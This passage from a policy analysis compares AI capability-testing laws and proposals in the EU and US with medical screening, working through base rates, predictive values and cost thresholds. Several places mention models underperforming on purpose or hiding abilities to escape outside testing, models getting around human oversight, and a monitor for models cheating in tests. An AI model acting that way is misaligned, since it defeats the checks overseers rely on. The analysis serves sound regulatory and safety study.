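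The duty itself is short. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate their models by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The article names no particular danger and sets no pass mark. A voluntary code of practice supplies the detail, and a developer that does not follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Companies that sign the code must assess four risks:

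- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Under the code, testing works much like a screening service. Developers run light tests at set points, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of compute, and investigate further if the results are worrying. At a minimum, they must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market. Its testers must be as skilled as realistic misusers at drawing out the model's abilities, and must guard against the model underperforming on purpose. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

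Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer has searched and found nobody qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the new model is no more dangerous than an older one that counts as safe. This requires that the developer foresee no new kind of harm and that the new model score no higher than the older one on a set of light benchmarks. Because these benchmarks help decide which models get outside testing, a model that hid its abilities on them could escape that testing if nothing else revealed those abilities.

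The code sets firmer requirements than the Act for what a developer must do after a positive result. A developer may continue with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and must add safeguards and assess it again. But the developer also decides what "acceptable" means, by defining its own measurable tiers of capability and adding a safety margin for errors in testing. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same score while both following the code.

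Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to use its own powers. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows its AI Office to test a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. This is closer to testing on suspicion than to screening. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand the model's weights (its learned parameters) and any access that the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off logging, which should stop the company from learning what the test contains.

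Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask for safeguards if such a test raises "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In an emergency, the Commission can block a release before opening formal proceedings, but only if the developer appears to have breached the Act. A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach, so officials would have to identify something the developer had apparently failed to do, such as reducing the risk.

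Open-weight models are covered, because the Act applies however a model reaches the market. Whether it covers internal use is less clear. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that arise from development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exemption for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. A finished model that staff use every day therefore seems to be covered, while one still in development may not be. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, where the Act's coverage is least clear.

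### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its text is a fair guide to all three.

The Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how the developer sets capability thresholds, checks whether its models reach them, uses outside assessors and decides on release. When it releases a new model, the developer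 must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

The law therefore requires testing only indirectly, by holding developers to the tests they have promised to run. It does not specify a test, a threshold or an acceptable rate of missed cases, so a developer could comply by promising weak tests and running them. This could lead cautious lawyers to advise promising less, although publication lets outsiders see how little a company has promised.

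Developers must look for a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but the law's definition of this risk does not mention help given to a human hacker. A developer could therefore follow the law without testing whether its model can help human hackers, one of the abilities that most concern governments.

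Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual outside audit from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that California and New York have no equivalent. In the Senate's version, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and examines its internal controls, but does not have to repeat a capability test or judge whether a threshold is set at the right level. Such an audit might catch a laboratory that had skipped its tests, but it would not replace a confirmatory test.

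The state cannot stop a release because of a positive result. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but releasing a dangerous model is not a violation if the developer has followed its framework and described the risk honestly. Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee before they operate a frontier model in Illinois, whatever their test results.

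The Illinois bill is clearer than the EU's Act about internal use. It requires large developers to manage the risks of using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and normally to report on those risks every three months. Open-weight release counts as deployment and carries the same duties as a hosted service, although nobody can undo such a release. Developers below the revenue limit only have to publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The limit spares small companies the cost, but it is hard to defend as a way of choosing whom to screen, because the danger a model poses to the public does not depend on its developer's revenue.

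### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking ability, in June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Officials finalised the testing framework in August. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and may help choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

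Unlike under the state laws, the government sets a single threshold for everyone, and a positive result can lead to something like treatment, because early access may let defenders fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Keeping the benchmark secret should make it harder for developers to train a model towards a particular score, but it also stops independent researchers from checking the test's accuracy.

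Trump's AI executive order cannot make testing compulsory. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final text rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Britain has also declined to legislate, and its AI Security Institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code praised the institute for recruiting specialists from the leading AI companies, even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Voluntary schemes like these make it harder to argue that compulsion is necessary, because a law would add only the models that developers would otherwise have withheld and the tests they would have refused or cut short.

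### Bills before Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of models above a compute threshold would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The department would have 90 days to set up the testing programme, which would include classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

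This programme is clearly compulsory screening, but its target is very broad. The harms it covers include serious erosion of civil liberties and of labour markets, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It is hard to imagine a test of an unreleased model that could detect either. LegisTrack describes stiff penalties for developers that do not comply, but no set consequence for a model that performs badly in testing. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, due in Congress within 360 days. The programme is therefore a survey in Wilson and Jungner's sense, and it would not protect anyone until Congress acted on the results.

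Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10²⁶ operations, and then sorts developers by size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model.
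- Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a framework and have an annual audit.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a verification organisation that the government has licensed.

A threshold that counts spending as well as sales covers some well-funded companies that Illinois's revenue limit would miss. Under Illinois's limit, a company that spent billions and sold almost nothing would avoid the heavier duties.

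Developers would set their own capability thresholds, as in Illinois, but the verifier would judge whether the result was good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the 2018 principle that a screening programme should do more good than harm, but it applies to the model instead of the programme. The bill gives no method for weighing the two. The verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information or abilities overturn an earlier finding. It does not have to approve each release, so a developer could release a new model between reports.

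Under the bill, a verifier can lose its licence if models it has checked turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Both the verifier and the developer must keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years, which would help investigators find out why a test missed something. They do not have to keep a copy of the model.

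If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

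These orders would have much less effect on open-weight models. The bill treats releasing weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new risk assessment, but the developer may publish that assessment on the day of release. A later order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly acting with the developer, but probably not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

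Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed in June 2026 that independent testers examine models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with power to block a release. This would link a positive result to a consequence more closely than the FRONTIER Act does, so a false positive would do more harm.

All of these plans need tests reliable enough to support the decisions based on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for a federal law because its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". On this view, the proposal lists duties that can't be carried out until earlier, missing steps are completed. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. It gives a new official 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, whether or not researchers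 have settled on good methods by then. Agencies may also struggle to find the staff.

### Who decides which models to treat

Wilson and Jungner called for an agreed policy on whom to treat. The three state laws leave that policy to each developer, as if every hospital chose its own blood-sugar level for diagnosing diabetes. The EU code specifies what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but lets the developer set the threshold. Under the American executive order, the government sets the threshold and developers choose whether to take part. The Risk Evaluation Act has no policy until Congress writes one. The FRONTIER Act has a rule for imminent catastrophe and a general standard for everything else.

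Lawmakers have a reason for this vagueness, because models' abilities change quickly and a threshold written into a statute could be out of date before the first test. But if every company uses its own threshold, nobody can add up the positive results or compare them across companies. The lack of a rule matters most for borderline models. The EU code's safety margin is the closest thing to a rule, and developers choose its size.

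| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Who tests, and when | What a positive result leads to | Agreed policy on whom to treat? | Internal use and open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and voluntary code (in force) | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission adds | Developer, and usually outside evaluators under the code, before market release; the Commission can also test | Under the code, no release until the developer judges the risk acceptable; the Commission may seek restriction or recall | Partly: the developer draws the line | Open weights covered; internal use unclear during development |
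| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Mainly large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Developer, as its own framework provides | Whatever the framework provides | Blank | Broadly as in Illinois |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | The same group | Developer, as its own framework provides; annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Whatever the framework provides; fines for violations | Blank | Both covered; no extra step before open release |
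| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability | Government, if the developer agrees, before release | Early access for government and trusted partners | Partly: the government draws the line, but nobody has to act | Concerned with release |
| Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers above a compute limit | Department of Energy, before release | Evidence and advice for Congress | Blank | Concerned with release |
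| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with duties that rise with company size | Developer; licensed verifiers review the largest at least every six months | Corrective advice; suspension if catastrophe is imminent | Partly: a rule for emergencies and a general standard | Both covered, but orders are weak once weights are public |

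## Base rates and the arithmetic of when testing pays

Whether a test is worth requiring depends on how accurate it is, what share of the models are dangerous, and what each kind of mistake costs, so the same test can be worth requiring for one group of models and a waste of money for another. The accuracy and cost figures in the worked examples below are illustrative round numbers, not measurements of any real test.

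### What a positive result means

Suppose developers release 40 models in a year and 4 of them are above a capability threshold, a base rate of 10%. A test with a sensitivity of 80% will on average flag 3.2 of those 4. If its specificity is 90%, it will also flag 3.6 of the other 36. Only 3.2 of the 6.8 flagged models are above the threshold, so the positive predictive value is 47%.

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. If p is the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

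positive predictive value = (p × Se) ÷ (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

The numerator is the share of all models that the test flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

Suppose a law covers 1,000 models and only the same 4 are dangerous. The test still finds 3.2 of them on average, but it also flags almost 100 others, so the predictive value drops to about 3%.

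| | 40 models, 4 above the threshold | 1,000 models, 4 above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 0.4% |
| Correctly flagged | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3.6 | 99.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 3% |
| Share of cleared models that are above the threshold | 2.4% | 0.09% |
| Predictive value after a confirmatory test | 94% | 37% |

Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence Threshold (ϕe) and the Geometry of Screening Curves*, calculated the base rate below which the drop becomes steep. It is √(1 − Sp) ÷ (√Se + √(1 − Sp)), or 26% for this test. Both groups in the table are well below it. Balayla also describes a paradox in which screening that leads to effective prevention makes the condition rarer, and so makes the same test's positive results less reliable. Something similar could happen with AI if developers learned to remove dangerous abilities before the official test.

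The last row of the table assumes a confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In the smaller group, this test leaves 2.88 true positives and only 0.18 false ones. But it clears some dangerous models that the first test had caught, so overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. The calculation also assumes the two tests make independent errors. If the second test shared the first one's weaknesses and cleared only half of the wrongly flagged models, the predictive value would be 62%.

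False alarms also build up when developers test for several dangers, or test repeatedly. *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2022) combined 116 studies of American screening tests for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. It estimated that a healthy woman who follows the official guidelines has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her life, and a healthy man 38.9%. If developers tested for the four risks named in the EU code of practice, with a specificity of 90% for each, 34% of models below every threshold would fail at least one test, and 72% would after three rounds of testing. Those two percentages again assume independent errors. Repeated tests of one model probably go wrong for the same reasons, so the true figures are probably lower.

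The false-positive rate also depends on the rule for combining results. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) considers a system that checks people against 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person matches 0.5% of the time. An innocent person has practically no chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance. But if any 15 will do, the system flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. There are far too few AI models for that rate to matter, but a developer that runs hundreds of tasks and investigates any striking score has the same problem on a smaller scale.

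### Testing, doing nothing, or safeguarding everything

A test with a low predictive value can still be worth using if the benefit of a real find is large enough compared with the harm and expense of a false alarm. In the early American programmes for classical phenylketonuria, about one in twenty positive results was correct, and screening was still worthwhile.

A doctor whose patient might be ill can do nothing, treat without testing, or test and act on the result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to choose among these options. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", treat without testing if it is above a higher "test-treatment threshold", and test only if it is between the two.

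The same reasoning works for AI models. Let B be the loss averted by responding to a model that is above the threshold, R the cost of the response (added safeguards, restricted access or delay), and T the cost of the test. Responding to a dangerous model gains B − R, and responding to any other model wastes R. Testing is better than doing nothing when:

p × Se × (B − R) > (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × R + T

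The left side is the gain from the dangerous models that the test catches. The right side is the cost of false alarms plus the cost of testing. Testing is better than taking precautions with every model when:

(1 − p) × Sp × R > p × (1 − Se) × (B − R) + T

The left side is what testing saves by avoiding responses to models that don't need one, and the right side is the loss from the dangerous models it misses, plus the cost of testing.

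The next table uses the accuracy figures from the first example and sets R at 1 and T at 0.05, so a test costs a twentieth as much as a response.

| Loss averted (B) | Do nothing if the base rate is below | Safeguard every model if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 77% |
| 10 | 2% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% |

With B at 10, testing is clearly the best choice for the group of 40 models but a mistake for the group of 1,000, whose base rate of 0.4% is too low. If B is 100, testing the 1,000 becomes worthwhile, even though 97% of positive results are wrong. For the 40, it would then be better to require the safeguards for every model than to test. Testing would miss 0.8 of a dangerous model on average, a net loss of about 79, and would spare 32 other models a response, a gain of 1 each.

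High stakes therefore favour screening when dangerous models are rare, but when such models are common, high stakes favour skipping the test and treating every model as dangerous, much as Wilson and Jungner suggested for intestinal worms.

If B is smaller than R, testing is never worthwhile, however accurate the test. This could happen if safeguards did little to stop misuse, or if people who were refused access to the model could download an equally capable one. So how well responses work in practice matters at least as much as how well tests work.

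The test also has to be cheap enough. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, warn that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even when the probability of disease is between the two thresholds. With B at 10, the example test is not worth doing at any base rate if it costs more than 63% as much as a response. A question set would easily cost less than that, but a long trial with human participants might not if the response were only a modest filter.

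A less sensitive test narrows the range of base rates at which testing is worthwhile, at both ends. If sensitivity were 40% instead of 80%, testing would be worthwhile for base rates between 4% and 13% with B at 10, and between 0.4% and 1.4% with B at 100. The formulas can also make testing look worse than it is. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that they treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed, when many tests produce a graded score and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Ignoring this leads to too little testing. Most capability tests also produce a graded score, so a regulator could make the cut-off stricter as dangerous models became more common and relax it as they became rarer.

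People may not follow the arithmetic even when they have the numbers. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report that calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment favour treating once the probability of disease reaches 2% to 3%. Most doctors say they would wait for 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about a death from untreated disease. In a study in Rwanda, including cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Regulators may have a similar bias, because a company will complain at once if they hold back its harmless model, but nobody may ever trace an attack to a model they let through.

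### How many models are above a threshold

In this debate, "base rate" can mean the share of models above a capability threshold, which is p in the formulas, or how often a model above the threshold goes on to contribute to serious harm, which is part of B. Mixing them up counts the same uncertainty twice. *The threshold model revisited* describes this error in medicine, where it arises if the definition of a disease already includes the bad outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. An AI regulator would make the same mistake by calling a model dangerous only if it was likely to cause a disaster, then discounting the disaster again because it was unlikely.

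Published classifications give some idea of the first base rate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) collected those of the three leading American developers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The biological column below refers to the companies' lower thresholds, which broadly cover giving people with limited expertise or resources serious help with known weapons. The cyber column shows how many times each model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network.

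| Model | Date | Developer's verdict on the lower biological threshold | Complete cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Treated as above | Not given |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Treated as above | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Below | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Treated as above | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Treated as above | 0 of 10 |
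| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Not given | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Treated as above | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Treated as above | 6 of 10 |

Developers treated six of the seven models with a biological verdict as above the lower threshold. If six in seven were the true base rate, testing would be pointless in every row of the earlier table, and a law should require the safeguards for all leading models. But the true share could be much lower, because these companies responded to a positive screening result without a confirmatory test. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its threshold, and Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its own threshold.

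The companies' higher biological thresholds cover capabilities such as expert-level help with new weapons. No developer in the table has declared a model above one of these thresholds, though Anthropic found it "less clear" that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were below. For three recent models, Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the developers presented their tests as ruling out that level of capability. We can infer very little about the base rate from three negatives. Even if the models were a random sample and the tests were perfect, all three would test negative one time in twenty if 63% of models were above the threshold.

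Base rates can change quickly. No model in the table had completed the simulated cyberattack before April 2026, and then both of that month's models did. Anterola and colleagues propose using any reliable completion as a minimum threshold for all developers. The number of positives also depends on whose threshold is used. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as highly capable in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. Only GPT-5.5 was therefore positive under its own developer's rules, though both models were positive under OpenAI's.

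Models from other developers are harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed about their flagship models. On biological and chemical risk, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as above its threshold as a precaution, and Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below even its early-warning level. Anthropic's entry lists the thresholds its tests addressed, but not whether the model crossed them. The other five companies gave no classification. Because six classifications are missing and OpenAI's precaution may have been unnecessary, anywhere from none to seven of the eight models could have been above a comparable threshold.

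*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) reports that 23% of high-performing specialised biological design tools had potential for misuse. This rough figure is within the range where testing is worthwhile if B is 10, although "potential for misuse" is a looser standard than a capability threshold. Laws that select models by training compute will probably miss most of these tools, which tend to need much less compute than general-purpose models.

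Compute-based laws will cover many more general-purpose models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ operations, the limit in the American state laws, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's limit of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. These models are hard to count. To find lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searches leaderboards for scores that match those of models known to be above the limit.

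The base rate won't necessarily fall as the number of models grows. Many new models will be less capable than the best models of their day, but they may be more capable than the best models of two years earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and proprietary models at four to eight months. If the threshold stays fixed, a capability that one model has this year could soon be common. If it does become common, the base rate will rise into the range where testing is worthwhile and then above it. Once it is above that range, the law should either stop requiring tests for that capability and require safeguards for every model, or require tests for a higher level of the capability.

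### What a mandate adds

The formulas so far compare testing with no testing. A mandate helps only with dangerous models whose developers would otherwise skip the test or ignore the result.

In the group of 40 models, with B at 10, testing yields a net gain of 23.2, in units of the cost of one response. Suppose the developers of 30 of those models, including 3 of the 4 dangerous ones, would have tested and responded anyway. The mandate then adds only the gain from testing the other 10 models, which is 5.8. If it also makes the developers of the first 30 repeat their tests, and the repeat tests change no decisions, the gain falls to 4.3.

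Companies that test voluntarily may also be the most likely to have dangerous models, since the leading developers have the most capable systems and the largest safety teams. If the base rate among the remaining 10 models were 1%, requiring tests of them would do more harm than good with B at 10 but would be worthwhile with B at 100.

Twelve developers have published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting deployment. For these companies, a mandate would mostly make existing promises legally binding.

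The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests where mandatory screening would change more. It graded nine companies in July 2026 and urged four of them to publish a full safety framework: the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral. At a fifth company, xAI, it found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. These five are more than half of the companies graded, but some of them may run tests that they do not publish. Three of the five are in China, where American and European regulators have little power except over access to their own markets. Mistral is in the EU and is already legally required to test any model with systemic risk, yet it received the lowest score of the nine.

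Voluntary practice can also get worse. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. If this continued, a law would be worth more, because companies would otherwise ignore more positive test results. But some practices that look voluntary may be a response to the law. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Assuming they would have done so anyway makes a mandate look less useful than it is.

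### How late a test might be

The worked examples treat sensitivity as a single number, but a test is more likely to catch a model far above the threshold than one just past it. Bova and two colleagues at Teesside University built this difference into a mathematical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*.

One way to model testing is to place all dangers on one scale and arrange the tests along it by severity. At each level, the tests have some rate of detecting an AI system that has reached it. The system's estimated danger is the highest level any test has shown it to reach. If the detection rate is a constant r, the probability that the tests miss a system that has passed a threshold by a distance d is e^(−r × d). With r at 0.5, the tests miss a system one unit past the threshold 61% of the time and a system five units past it 8% of the time, so their sensitivity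 is 39% in the first case and 92% in the second.

This is a disadvantage for screening, because the first systems to cross a threshold are usually only just past it. In the researchers' simulations, which use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, weaker tests detect a crossing after an average of 1.5 steps of AI progress, and tests with four times the detection rate detect it after 0.5. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 beyond level 6, perhaps because nobody has funded harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to 40% with the weaker tests but is still only about 10% with the stronger ones.

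In another simulation, funding for tests is generous at first but runs out as companies compete. The estimates initially get more accurate. Then AI systems outgrow the tests, and large errors appear just past the threshold, after a period in which everyone had reason to trust the results. The researchers conclude that a limited budget should be split between tests close to current abilities and tests for more severe dangers.

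The model assumes that tests never give false positives, which removes the main drawback of screening. With perfect specificity, the example with B at 10 would justify testing at base rates above 0.7%, rather than 2%. The model also assumes that one scale can rank every danger, that results carry over from one system to the next, and that new tests make errors independently of old ones. Its detection rates are invented, and the researchers could not work out the real rates from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group. The model can therefore explain why tests might lag behind progress, but it can't predict by how much.

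### Putting a figure on the harm

Anterola and colleagues try to estimate the harm itself. For each type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm that a success causes. The harm due to AI is the difference between the totals with and without it. In one example, ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation starts with 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that AI adds 10% more. If 60% of those 5,000 added attempts succeed, matching Mythos Preview's six completions in ten, and each success causes $4 million in harm, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

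A model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across ten types of attack if anyone could use it online. The researchers assume that open weights would double this to $135.8 billion. Safety filters would reduce the harm from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion.

On these figures, B depends on the response and on whether the weights are public, as well as on the model. Moving a model from public access to vetted customers would avert about $67.6 billion, while adding filters would avert $28.6 billion. Neither would avert much once the weights were public.

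By the same calculation, a publicly available model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. A test of advanced hacking would clear that model. Part of the $49.9 billion is an artefact, because the researchers assume that weaker models add just as much phishing and fraud, which is probably unrealistic. But if the figure is even roughly right, most AI-assisted cybercrime comes from abilities well below the threshold, and screening for advanced hacking would not reduce it.

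The inputs are mostly judgements. The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the split between types of attack to add up to that total, and they did not base the figures for release conditions on measurements. They count no benefit from defenders using AI. They also disclose an inconsistency. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of the ransomware attack gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they took from the simulation.

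### Catastrophes with no track record

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a total for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that they could check some of their numbers against incident data, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often people attempt them, how often they succeed, or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, from planning to release, but they have no outcomes to check those estimates against.

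A critic could reasonably call this exercise empty, since anyone can justify any policy by choosing a suitable probability of disaster. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept much of this criticism in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Other industries set numerical limits. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. But estimates of AI risk are still "highly unreliable", and companies have an incentive to produce low ones.

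One reply is to work with ranges and check whether the decision changes anywhere within them. In the cyber calculation it often doesn't. Replacing the $500 billion starting figure with the lowest estimate reduces the added harm from public access to $13.6 billion a year. Keeping the original figure but assuming that defensive AI cancels out all the added phishing, fraud and simple malware leaves about $18 billion. Both are far above the researchers' $1 billion benchmark, which they borrow from California's definition of a catastrophic incident. At the lowest starting figure, their guesses about how much AI helps attackers would have to be about fourteen times too high to change the conclusion. An error that large is possible, because nobody has measured those quantities.

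Ranges help less with biological weapons, because there is no record of attacks from which to estimate how much delaying a model lowers the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model costs $1 billion and that a pandemic caused by an attack would cost $10 trillion. Delay is then worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 10,000. If the reduction is 1 in 1,000, B is ten times R, and testing is justified at base rates between 2% and 31%. If it is 1 in a million, B is a hundredth of R, and testing is not justified at any base rate.

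In such a case, the calculation shows where the disagreement lies. These two people could agree about the accuracy of the test and the number of models above the threshold, and a better benchmark would not bring them closer. Evidence about which steps of an attack are hardest, and whether AI makes them easier, might change their minds. A cheaper response would also help. If restricting a model to vetted users cost $10 million instead of $1 billion, it would be worth its cost even at the sceptic's own figure, a reduction of 1 in a million.

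Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then basing most decisions on those thresholds, which are easier to check. They would use training compute only as an initial filter. In their view, regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the choice involves weighing one group's losses against another's.

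## Studies of how accurate capability tests are

To measure a test's sensitivity and specificity, investigators need some models known to be above a capability threshold and others known to be below it. Medical researchers can confirm who has a disease by doing a biopsy or waiting to see whether the disease appears. The Galleri investigators could calculate that their blood test had detected only 31% of cancers because the others were found within a year. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon may never be detected this way, because a person who wants the weapon would have to use the model, and researchers cannot ethically recruit such a person for an experiment.

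The results below are therefore scores, comparisons with human experts and assessors' judgements. None is a sensitivity or a specificity, so none can replace the 80% and 90% assumed in the worked examples. The AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time it published its trends report, but testing a system does not by itself establish whether it has a dangerous capability.

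Error rates are easier to estimate when people can check the answers by hand. The institute (AISI) has a monitor to detect models cheating in capability tests. AISI staff identified examples of cheating by hand and used them to estimate how often the monitor missed one. The closest equivalent for help with weapons is a trial in which people attempt practical work with and without a model.

### Virology questions

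The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a widely used biology test. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions are about practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment went wrong, and many include images. In the multiple-response format, respondents must select every correct answer, which is probably one reason even specialists score low.

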